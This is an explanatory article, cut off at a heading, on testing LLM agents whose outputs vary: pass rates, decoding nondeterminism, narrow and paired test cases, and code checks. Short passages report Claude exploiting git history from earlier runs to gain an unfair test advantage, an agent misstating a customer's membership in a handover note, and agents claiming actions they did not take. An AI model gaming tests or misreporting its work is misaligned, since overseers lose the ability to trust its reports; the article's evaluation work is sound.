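# Designing test cases for AI systems whose outputs vary: assertions, repeated runs and failure diagnosis

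## Why outputs vary between runs, and what a test case consists of

Software testing means running a program on a chosen input and checking what it does. In the simplest kind, the tester writes down the expected result in advance, and the test passes if the program returns exactly that. This method does not suit systems built on large language models, which produce text piece by piece from learned probabilities. Asking such a system the same question twice may produce two differently worded answers, both good, or one good answer and one bad one.

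The problem is larger for an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can query a database, issue a payment or edit a file, and then continue based on the result. An agent's actions, as well as its wording, can differ between runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the correctness of agents "distributional rather than point-valued". A test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though the system has not changed. Software engineers call such tests flaky and normally treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, instead treats variation as a property of the agent that the testing method has to accommodate.

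### A late refund request

One example is an AI support agent that handles complaints for an online shop. It has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and issue store credit. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and store credit within 60. A customer asks for a refund on an 80-euro item bought 45 days ago, and keeps insisting after the agent refuses. The policy rules out a refund at 45 days but allows store credit, so in a good run the agent refuses the refund, offers store credit, and does not give in. The following terms describe a test of this behaviour.

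| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One test: an input, a starting state and the assertions that a correct run must satisfy | The customer's messages, a database holding the 45-day-old order, and statements about what must be true |
| Run | One attempt by the system at a case | One conversation, from the first message to the last |
| Suite | A set of cases that a team runs and reports together | Cases on refunds, credit and cancellations |
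| Assertion | A statement about a run that is either true or false | "No refund exists for this order" |
| Code check | An assertion that a program decides, always with the same verdict on the same run | A database query that looks for a refund on the order |
| Judge | A language model that decides whether an output satisfies a written assertion | A model that reads the reply and decides whether it offers store credit |
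| Transcript | The full record of a run: messages, tool calls and tool results | The conversation plus every look-up, refund or credit call |
| End state | What is true in the environment after the run | The refunds and credits in the database |
| Pass rate | The probability that a run of a given case passes, estimated from repeated runs | 0.9, if nine runs in ten would pass in the long run |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same definitions under other names, with "task" for a case, "trial" for a run and "outcome" for the end state. It separates the transcript from the end state because the two may not match. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. The refund agent can make the opposite error, politely and correctly refusing a refund in its last message after issuing one two steps earlier.

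Anthropic also outlines a test case in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks the status of the ticket and the refund, whether the agent called certain tools (with a refund of at most 100), and whether the conversation stayed within ten turns. A judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had fetched. Most test cases for conversational agents need both kinds of check, because a database query cannot measure how clear an explanation was.

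### From an expected output to a probability

An ordinary software assertion has the form

f(x) = y

where x is the input, f the program and y the one correct output. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) traces the breakdown of this form to the outputs themselves: they are natural language, which has many acceptable versions and leaves room for subjective judgment. Bhardwaj replaces it with

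P[ f(x) ⊨ φ ] ≥ θ

which reads: the probability that the output for x has property φ is at least θ. In the refund case, x is the customer's side of the conversation together with the starting database, φ might be "no refund exists and the agent has offered store credit", and θ is a number that the shop chooses, say 0.95.

The new form makes two changes. It replaces the text y with a property φ to allow for harmless variation, since a thousand differently worded refusals can all satisfy φ. It also adds the threshold θ to deal with harmful variation, where some runs satisfy φ and others do not. Both changes are needed, because a team that uses only φ still relies on a single run as evidence, while a team that uses only θ measures how often the agent produces one particular wording.

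For an agent, f(x) has to mean the whole run. In Bhardwaj's formal definition, the evaluator (the function that returns 1 for an acceptable run and 0 otherwise) takes only the input and the final output. The refund agent may make an improper payment and still end with a faultless message, so the evaluator also needs the transcript and the end state.

The true pass rate can't be observed directly, so the tester estimates it by running the case n times and dividing the number of passes by n. If the true pass rate is 0.7, two successive runs of an unchanged system disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A pass yesterday and a failure today are therefore very weak evidence that anything has changed.

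Requirements of this kind are older than language-model agents. *ProbTest* (2025), a method for unit-testing programs that use randomness by design, starts from requirements such as "property Q must hold with probability 0.99", and the tester enters the largest tolerable violation probability, here 0.01. The meaning of such a probability depends on what it is measured over. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, draws many different prompts from a distribution and estimates how often the response is safe across them, whereas the pass rate of a test case is measured over repeated runs of one input. An average over a suite combines variation across inputs with variation across runs, so it can hide how failures are distributed. An agent that passes 90% of all runs may fail one run in ten on every case, or every run on one case in ten. The first agent is unreliable everywhere,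 while the second probably lacks specific knowledge or a specific instruction.

The judge also adds variation, because it is a language model too and may give different verdicts on the same transcript. Bhardwaj handles this by treating the agent and evaluator together as a single random process. The estimate describes the pair, so a reader cannot tell from a low pass rate which of them is at fault.

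### Where variation enters

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the sources of variation into layers, and their own running example is also a support agent in a refund dispute. The innermost layer is token sampling. A token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again for the next position. With scores z and a setting T called the temperature, token i gets the probability

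p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy version in which the agent has four possible next moves with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next move | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
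| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, then, more than a third of runs begin with something other than the look-up. (A real tokenizer splits the name of a tool into several fragments, so two runs part at the first fragment that differs.)

The agent loop around the token loop turns this into a testing problem. The software parses the generated text into an action, a tool executes the action, and the result enters the context for the next round. A different token may change only the phrasing in a plain chatbot, but in the refund agent it can determine whether the purchase date ever enters the context. A run that begins with a look-up has "45 days" in its context from then on, while a run that goes straight to the refund tool does not.

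*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents that place orders in a record system, using groups of five identical runs. With sampling on, a Llama-based agent posted orders with different clinical content across runs in 28 of the 43 groups that placed orders, sometimes with a different medication or dose. Across all configurations, 38 groups had differing orders but the same pass/fail verdict on every run, and 36 of those groups failed all five runs, each time in a different way. A steady pass rate of zero can therefore hide several distinct faults, which testers can distinguish only by reading the transcripts.

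The constructed context can also vary between runs. The software assembles the model's input from the customer's message, instructions, conversation history, memory and retrieved documents. If retrieval returns the 30-day refund rule on one run and both rules on the next, the model receives two different inputs, even if the tester typed the same message. Parsing can add further variation, since a malformed tool call may trigger a retry. A slow response may also time out and send the agent down a fallback path.

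Tools and live data also vary, as databases change and time passes. In the refund case, if the tester stores a fixed purchase date but uses the real clock, the order will be 61 days old after 16 more days. Store credit will no longer be available, and a correct agent will start to fail the test. The case needs either a fixed clock or a purchase date that the test software sets to 45 days before each run. It also needs a fresh database for each run, so that credit issued in one run doesn't carry over to the next. Leftover data also affected Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history from earlier runs.

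Test authors can remove this outer layer of variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining difference between runs comes from the model.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove it

Outputs often vary between runs even with sampling switched off, because of how servers do arithmetic. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the token with the highest probability (greedy decoding), so in theory the same input should yield the same text.

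Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model performs an enormous number of these additions for every token.

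The numbers behind a model's answer can vary between runs mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size. Its low-level routines, called kernels, add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. For example, the first row of a matrix product comes out differently when the graphics processor (GPU) computes it alone than when it computes 2,047 other rows alongside. Standard kernels have this dependence, and those without it are called "batch-invariant". Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the numbers behind one customer's answer depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that the GPU's many parallel cores finish in unpredictable order and so add numbers in unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is at best incomplete,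 because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU gives identical bits every time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Without those kernels, the most common text occurred only 78 times, so a test that used it as the expected output would have failed 922 of the 1,000 runs. An assertion that the answer places Feynman's birth in New York would have accepted both wordings.

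Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied in probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. When they ran models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one small reasoning model's answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens under a common 16-bit number format. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

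For agents, the consequences can be serious. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and located the first token at which pairs of runs differed. For one agent, the median position was token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding delayed the split but did not prevent it, and benchmark scores still varied between runs. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose path it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

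Some researchers still find temperature 0 good enough for their purpose. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats it as deterministic for reporting while acknowledging that it is not strictly so. This assumption is defensible for short answers, which leave little room for an early difference to grow, but it is a poor one for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

Some testers cannot set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the parameter, and M-GATE's researchers had to leave it out for some reasoning models. Batch-invariant serving is mainly an option for teams that run their own servers, since a team that calls a hosted model depends on how the provider runs it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that users of this open-source serving engine must switch on and that may slow it down. LMSYS's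 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same approach in a rival engine. In Thinking Machines Lab's own timing, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds in the faster of its two deterministic versions.

Numerical effects also persist at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities and found noticeable shifts wherever a probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. Outputs then vary because of both these shifts and random sampling.

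### What a fixed seed leaves open

A sampling decoder takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, model, context and numerical conditions, it draws the same tokens, because each identical step produces an identical context for the next. vLLM's documentation shows an example with temperature 0.7, a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels. A team that controls its servers, tools and data can therefore make a run repeatable, which is useful for replaying a failure. At temperature 0, the seed has no effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three different seeds only as labels for its temperature-0 runs, and the results still varied.

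However, repeating a run with the same seed does not show how often the agent fails. Suppose the refund agent gives in to the insistent customer in one run out of ten. A team that fixes a single seed has a 90% chance of choosing one where the agent refuses. If it does, the test will pass every time, and a hundred repetitions will provide no more information than one. Customers' runs do not share that seed, so about one in ten customers who make this request will receive 80 euros that the policy does not allow.

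Forcing temperature 0 in the test can also change the system under test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another scored about the same at both. A test at temperature 0 would have badly underestimated the first agent if its users used it at 1.0. It is better to fix the starting state of the case, such as the order, the database and the clock, and leave the model at the settings customers will use. If the server accepts seeds, the team can give each run a different seed and record it, which lets the team replay a run without testing the same path every time.

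## One capability and one named failure per case

Once the test author has controlled the order, the clock and the database, they have to decide how much one case should cover. A single case can cover a whole support conversation and require everything a good agent would do: confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, refuse the refund, offer store credit and stay polite. Such a case resembles real use, but its results are hard to interpret.

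### Why broad cases are hard to interpret

Suppose a run passes only if it meets all five requirements, and the agent meets each of them 95% of the time. If the requirements are independent, so that breaking one makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The case fails almost one run in four, although the agent is fairly reliable on each requirement. The verdict also doesn't show which requirement failed. About 90% of the failing runs break exactly one, and it is equally likely to be any of the five. A new prompt could also raise the pass rate on one requirement from 85% to 95% and lower it on another from 95% to 85%. The pass rate of the case would stay the same, so the team would notice neither change.

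Independence is the weakest assumption here, since an agent that skips the look-up will probably get other things wrong too. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without it. If the parts succeed with probabilities p(1) to p(k), the probability that they all succeed is at least 1 − Σ(1 − p(i)) and at most the smallest p(i). For five parts at 95%, that range runs from 0.75, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 0.95, if they always occur together. The broad case may therefore pass more than 77% of the time, but a failing run may then contain several errors, and someone has to work out which came first.

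Experiments on instruction following show the compounding. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, each checkable by code. The models followed individual instructions fairly well, but the share of answers that followed every instruction fell sharply as the number of instructions grew. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer from each model broke at least one. *SWE-IF* (2025) describes a multiplicative decline in coding tasks, where even the best models scored below 90% on a single instruction.

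In September 2026, Husain, an engineer who teaches AI evaluation, tried Anthropic's new test-building plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant (*Claude's new auto eval tool*, 2026). The plugin wrote one evaluator for call transfers that covered four failures: asking for confirmation twice or not at all, speaking between the caller's consent and the transfer, speaking during or after the transfer, and mentioning the tool's mechanics aloud. A conversation passed only if it avoided all four, so a failing result alone did not identify which had occurred. Husain wanted one failure per evaluator, or at least a split between the confirmation check, which needed a judge, and the other three, which code could check. *AI Evals*, a guide he wrote with Shreya Shankar, says the most common mistake people make with judges is having one check for several failures. A judge that checks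 for one kind of failure is easier to bring into agreement with human labels.

A team can solve part of the problem by recording each assertion separately, so that a failed run shows which one failed. This doesn't help when an early mistake keeps the agent from reaching a later decision. If the agent never looks up the order, the run contains no evidence about how it would have applied the 30-day limit to a 45-day-old purchase. The test situation therefore has to be narrow as well as the assertions.

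### What counts as one capability

"Capability" usually means something much broader than a test case can use. A label like "reasoning" doesn't help someone decide whether a refund case tests one thing or two. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, sorted what they measure into general capabilities, meaning broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, and specific applications. It counted 321 of the general kind and 118 of the specific kind.

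For test cases, a capability can be defined as the ability to answer one question correctly, given the information needed to answer it. Two requirements belong to different capabilities if the system can meet one and fail the other in the same run. By this definition, the refund conversation involves at least four capabilities.

| Question the agent has to settle | A run that gets only this wrong |
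|---|---|
| How old is the order? | The agent assumes a recent purchase without looking, and refunds it |
| Does the policy allow a refund at that age? | The agent reads "45 days" and refunds at the first request |
| Does the customer's insistence change the answer? | The agent refuses twice, then refunds |
| What may the agent offer instead? | The agent refuses throughout and never mentions store credit |

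Refusing a refund at 45 days and granting one at 20 days are opposite behaviours, but they belong to one capability because both correctly answer the same question about the policy. Refusing correctly and refusing politely are separate capabilities, even when a single sentence does both, because an agent can give the correct refusal rudely.

An author may have to split a capability after reading some runs, because its definition depends partly on how the system fails. For example, refusing at 31 days looks like the same capability as refusing at 45, but if the transcripts show that the agent handles 45 days and fails at 31, counting the days is probably a separate capability that the author overlooked.

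Ordinary software has components that programmers can test one at a time, but a language model has no separate component for negation or for dates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, which tests capabilities instead of components. The tester fills in a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. One type is the "minimum functionality test", a group of simple examples that targets one behaviour. A commercial system that classified text as positive or negative failed these tests 76.4% of the time for negation ("I didn't love the food") and never for names of people and places, a difference that an overall accuracy score would have hidden.

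In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList also included software for generating examples in bulk, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grid.

### Starting the run at the decision

A narrow question may arise only late in a conversation. The refund agent can't give in to an insistent customer until it has refused once, so the author has to bring each run to that point. Akka's *Eval cases and rules*, the documentation for a Java testing kit, describes three kinds of prepared start:

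- A replay sends a list of user messages first, and the system answers each one before the message that the test grades.
- A fixture puts the system directly into a named state, such as "refund refused once, order 45 days old".
- A failing-tool setup makes a chosen tool return an error, then continues with another setup.

With a replay, the agent writes its own earlier replies. In some runs it will issue the refund at the first request, so the run won't test how it responds when the customer insists. The early refund is a real failure, but the author should count it under the policy question. A fixture avoids the problem by starting every run after a refusal. *AI Evals* suggests a similar method called "N−1 testing", in which the tester supplies all but the last turn of a real conversation and checks what the system does next.

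A prepared start may make a test easier to pass. A recorded refusal may be clearer or firmer than the one the current agent would write, and a firm refusal may be easier for the agent to maintain. Only a replay proves that the system can reach the state by itself, so Akka labels fixtures as seeded starting points in its reports.

Making a tool fail on purpose tests behaviour that normal runs rarely show. If the order look-up returns an error, a refund agent should say that it can't confirm the purchase date, but a bad one may issue the refund anyway. Akka's kit won't run such an experiment if it can't make the tool fail, because the report would then show the system recovering from an error that never happened.

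Many failures can be reproduced without a long setup. *AI Evals* gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong return policy on the fourth turn of a conversation. The tester first asks about the return window in a single message. If the bot still gets it wrong, the earlier turns aren't needed to reproduce the failure, and the single message makes a shorter test case that is cheaper to run.

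### How to name the failure

A named failure is a one-sentence description of what the case is meant to catch. It needs a trigger, a wrong behaviour and observable evidence, each of which determines part of the test.

| Part | In the refund case | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer insists after the agent has refused a refund on a 45-day-old order | The input and the starting state |
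| Wrong behaviour | The agent issues a refund | The assertion, which states the opposite |
| Observable evidence | The database contains a refund for that order | Where the check looks |

A useful failure name states what the agent does wrong and what triggers it, such as "issues a refund after the 30-day limit when the customer insists". "Handles refunds badly" is too vague to tell the test's author what message to send or which record to inspect. Leaving out the trigger is a less obvious mistake. "Issues a refund after the limit" also describes an agent that never checked the date, which would need a different fix.

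Evidence matters because people read vague criteria differently. Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* contrasts "Sounds professional and accurate" with an assertion that the output assigns no owner to a task unless the source names one. Two reviewers can apply the second and reach the same result. Microsoft also requires that an assertion can be checked from the output alone. This works for a system that only writes text, but for an agent the rule also has to cover the transcript and the end state. Anthropic's similar standard for whole cases is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

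The absence of a refund is weak evidence that the agent did well, because an agent that crashes or says nothing also issues no refund. The refund case therefore also asserts that the agent offered store credit. If the agent made no offer, the team should record that as a separately named failure, not as giving in to the customer. The team decides separately how to combine the two results into one verdict and how to prove that the case detects the failure it names.

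### Finding failures worth naming

The most direct source of names is the system's own transcripts. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out a procedure borrowed from qualitative social research:

1. Collect about 100 varied transcripts, or generate some if the product has no users yet.
2. Have someone who knows the domain read them and write free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. That person should do at least the first 30 without a model's suggestions.
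3. Group similar notes into categories of failure.
4. Count the transcripts in each category, and keep reading until new ones stop adding or changing categories.

At first the reviewer notes only the earliest failure in each transcript, since later ones often follow from it. Suppose the shop's reviewer writes "refunded after third complaint", "gave in when customer threatened a bad review" and "refunded, never checked the date". All three conversations ended in an improper refund, but the first two notes belong under giving in to pressure and the third under skipped look-ups.

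A language model can propose groups of failures, but it may merge ones that need different repairs. *AI Evals* gives the example of "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" being grouped as login issues. The number of failures in each group and their severity then help the team decide which groups need a test case.

Reading 100 transcripts is a good way to find common failures, but it often misses rare ones. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, and a 90% chance of missing one that occurs in 0.1%. Anthropic also suggests looking for failures in bug reports and support tickets, and starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures.

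Prompt edits are another record of past failures. When a developer adds "make no exceptions to the 30-day limit, even if the customer is upset", the agent has probably made such an exception before. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this observation in *SPADE*, a system that writes assertions from prompt edits. They studied 19 language-model applications, each with three to eleven prompt versions, and sorted the edits into types such as instructions to include something, leave something out or keep to a length. SPADE gives each edit to GPT-4, which suggests criteria in words and then writes a Python function for each.

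One of their examples is a prompt for explaining why a film suits a particular viewer. The developer first asked for a concise note, then changed this to at most 100 words, and later banned any mention of race or other sensitive attributes. These edits yield assertions about length and forbidden content. The length edit also replaces a vague requirement with a checkable one.

Generating assertions this way produces too many, often more than 50 from a handful of edits. For one lecture-summary prompt with 14 versions, ten assertions were about the lecture's central thesis. Some assertions were also wrong. To check the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, for example, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the answer for phrases such as "unrelated".

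Extra assertions do harm because false failures accumulate. If one assertion wrongly rejects 3% of good runs and another rejects 4%, together they reject between 4% and 7%. SPADE therefore selects a small set that catches a required share of the known bad outputs and keeps false failures below a limit. On nine applications, it used 14% fewer assertions and produced 21% fewer false failures than simpler methods.

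*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,087 developer-written prompts with 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and the researchers checked samples. On the first pass the model missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so they had it reread each prompt for omissions. For a prompt that summarises financial tables, "no more than five highlights" is a good criterion because the prompt requires it and code can count the highlights. The researchers reject "specific and not overly broad" as too vague, and correct spelling because it has no particular connection to the task. However, any method that starts from prompts misses failures that nobody has noticed, because developers write no instructions against them.

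Practitioners disagree about writing cases before any failure has occurred. *AI Evals* generally advises against it, because the possible failures are endless and teams waste effort on imagined ones. Anthropic recommends writing tests that define planned abilities before the agent has them. *AI Evals* does make an exception for firm rules such as "never mention competitors", where the team knows exactly what success means. The 30-day limit is such a rule, so the shop can write that case on the first day. It would be much harder to predict that customers who threaten bad reviews get refunds more often than customers who plead.

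### Paired cases

An agent that refuses every refund always passes the 45-day case, so the suite needs a second case in which the agent must issue the refund. The customer, item and insistent messages are the same, but the customer bought the item 20 days ago. The named failure is "refuses a refund within the 30-day limit". If only the purchase date differs, the agent has to use it to pass both cases.

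While building tests for web search in Claude, Anthropic had to stop the model from searching needlessly without making it search too little. A model that searches for everything would have passed a suite containing only questions that need a search. The team therefore tested both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

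To test whether a model admits what it doesn't know, *AI Evals* recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Eval-driven development*, from Apache Magpie, an open-source project that builds agent skills for software maintainers, warns that if every case expects low confidence, a faulty skill that always reports low confidence will pass them all. It also calls for cases that look like one thing but are another, because such inputs confuse models in real use.

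The team should report the two pass rates separately, since an agent that always refuses averages 50% across the pair, just like one that guesses.

### New contexts, rewordings and the two kinds of suite

Adding cases doesn't always add coverage. "I want my money back" and "please refund this order" make the same request. Microsoft counts three rewordings as one prompt and starts a new scenario only when the context changes, for example through higher stakes, missing information or conflicting sources. The context of a refund request changes if the customer has lost the order number or says another employee promised the refund. The agent then has to find or weigh different information, and the right response may change.

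Rewordings are still useful because a system that handles one wording may fail on another. CheckList has a separate column for changes that should not affect the answer. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in messages to airlines, a commercial system classified the message's tone differently in 20.8% of the tests. Microsoft suggests three to five wordings per scenario. The team should group them under one case when reporting, or a single weakness will be counted as up to five failures. Apache Magpie applies the same principle to inputs. Three styles of crash report need separate cases only if the skill handles them differently.

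A case's purpose can also change over time. A regression suite covers behaviour the system already gets right, so its pass rate should be close to 100% and any drop suggests that something broke. A capability suite, as Anthropic and Microsoft call it, contains tasks the system can't yet do reliably, so that the team can see progress. ("Capability" here means a stretch goal, and a case in either suite should still test only one thing.) Once the system passes a capability case consistently, the team moves it to the regression suite. The refund limit belongs in the regression suite from the start, since the shop can't release an agent that breaks it.

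*AI Evals* is less favorable toward cases that always pass, and recommends running them less often or retiring them. In its examples, the decision depends on cost and the severity of the failure. A database check costs almost nothing and can run on every change, while an expensive judge that never finds a failure should run rarely, unless the failure would be very serious.

### When requirements interfere with each other

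The main objection to narrow cases is that real tasks combine several capabilities. An agent may handle each question well alone but fail when several arise together, and narrow cases won't reveal that failure.

There is good evidence for testing one capability per case. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions that code could check. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the separate success rates predicted. One model never wrote exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions in the same answer, although the two instructions are compatible. The 12% is a rough figure, as the paper's confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and the count depends on the statistical rule. When given twenty instructions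 drawn at random, some of them contradictory, models followed between 20% and 60% of them on average, compared with about 96% for a single instruction.

Harada and colleagues excluded contradictory instructions and still found that the success rate for individual instructions fell as more were added. The 95% in the opening calculation can therefore change with the number of instructions. A requirement that holds 95% of the time in its own case may hold less often in a full conversation.

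The usual remedy is to keep a few end-to-end cases beside the narrow ones. For the refund agent, one case could run from the first greeting to the closed ticket, with all five requirements and no prepared state. *AI Evals* recommends measuring the success of whole tasks first, then testing individual steps in the workflows that fail most. For tasks with several parts, Anthropic suggests partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer before failing is better than one that fails immediately.

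The narrow pass rates help the team interpret an end-to-end result. If five narrow cases each pass 95% of the time, and the agent does as well in the full conversation as in the narrow cases, the limits from *Odds Law* put the end-to-end rate between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the measured rate is 60%, over enough runs to rule out chance, either the agent does worse on at least one requirement in the full conversation than in its narrow case, or the conversation contains a requirement that no narrow case covers. The team can use the transcripts of the failed runs to identify the requirement, then write a new narrow case for it.

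## What code can check when the wording is free

A narrow case still needs assertions, and whoever writes them has to decide in advance how a program will recognise a correct run. Software testers call the means of telling a correct result from an incorrect one an oracle. For a function that adds two numbers, the oracle is the correct sum. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". This is much harder for a support agent, because nobody can list all the acceptable replies.

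Collecting labelled answers by hand rarely solves the problem. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that teams building on a ready-made model often have no labelled data, because they never had to train a model. People may also disagree about which answers are correct.

Test authors usually settle for an oracle that checks one property, such as "no refund exists for this order", and ignores everything else. Such an oracle can accept a bad run (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false failure). Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors misses and false alarms.

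### Seven kinds of code check

The table starts with the checks that leave the output least freedom. Each one can produce both errors, even in the refund case.

| Check | Example assertion | A good run it rejects | A bad run it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on a decision field | The field "decision" equals "refuse" | The agent writes "offer_credit", which is also correct | The field contains "refuse", but the agent has issued a refund |
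| Numeric tolerance | The credit is within 0.01 of 80 | The tool records cents, so the amount is 8000 | The agent credits 80 euros to the wrong customer |
| Schema and structure | The agent's closing record is valid JSON with a decision and a reason | The agent puts "Here is the summary:" before a correct record | The record is valid and its decision is "refund" |
| Presence or absence of strings | The reply contains "store credit" | "You can have an 80-euro voucher for our shop" | "Store credit isn't available either" |
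| End-state query | The database is the same as before the run | The customer accepts store credit and the agent issues it | The agent promises a refund but issues none |
| Tool-call constraint | The agent called the order look-up | The agent found the purchase date in the customer's profile | The agent looked up the order and ignored the date |
| Limit on turns or cost | The conversation has at most ten turns | The customer insists for twelve turns and the agent stays firm | The agent issues the refund on turn two |

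Exact matching suits fields with a small, fixed set of values. One of Apache Magpie's skills sorts software issues and returns a label such as BUG, a confidence level and a written rationale. Magpie's test software checks the label and confidence level for exact matches, and a judge grades the rationale. Some reports, such as "My script stopped working after the upgrade", fit two labels. For those, the test case expects low confidence and accepts either label. A team can also give the refund agent a decision field, but this only records the decision the agent reported, which may differ from what it did.

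A numeric check passes if |reported − expected| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. Anthropic describes a benchmark grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Rounding to two decimals changes a number by at most 0.005, so a tolerance of 0.005 would have accepted 96.12. It would also have accepted 96.129, which is not a correct rounding of the expected answer. Amounts of money rarely need a tolerance of more than a cent.

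A schema check only shows that a program can read the output. Apache Magpie warns that a test which passes on any valid JSON is "a format check", and calls this the most common mistake in early suites. Code can also check more informative structure. For a skill that merges several code reviews, Apache Magpie's cases check that the report has at least one finding from each review and that the worst finding has at least medium severity. Stray words before the JSON should fail a test only if another program has to parse the output.

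End-state queries ignore wording, so they often reduce both kinds of error, but their accuracy depends on how much of the database they compare. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found examples of both errors in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance afterwards. It then offered her a new flight for 186 dollars, and she accepted. The task's written assertions allowed the new booking, since they only required the old reservation to stay as it was. But the task also compared the whole database with a reference copy, so the new booking would have counted as a failure. The agent got full marks only because the simulated customer ended the conversation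 before the agent could book the flight.

In another task, the customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and saw that her membership was "regular", but described her as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The database was unchanged, so the run passed. A safer test queries only the rows that matter and also inspects what the agent passed to its tools.

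OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* separates an agent's choice of tool from the data it gives the tool. Checking the data is fairly safe because, for example, only one order number is correct. Requiring a particular tool is riskier because the agent may get the same information elsewhere.

Limits on turns, time or cost can catch agents stuck in a loop, but they are a poor measure of quality. On τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-5 took 124 seconds on average and Mistral-Large-3 took 29. Cao and colleagues' judge found that GPT-5 kept to the policy in 91% of runs and Mistral in 50%, so a one-minute limit would have favoured the worse agent. In the refund case, a tight limit is harmful because it rewards giving in, which is the quickest way to end the conversation. The team can record turns and cost for every run without using them to fail any.

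### Why keyword checks fail

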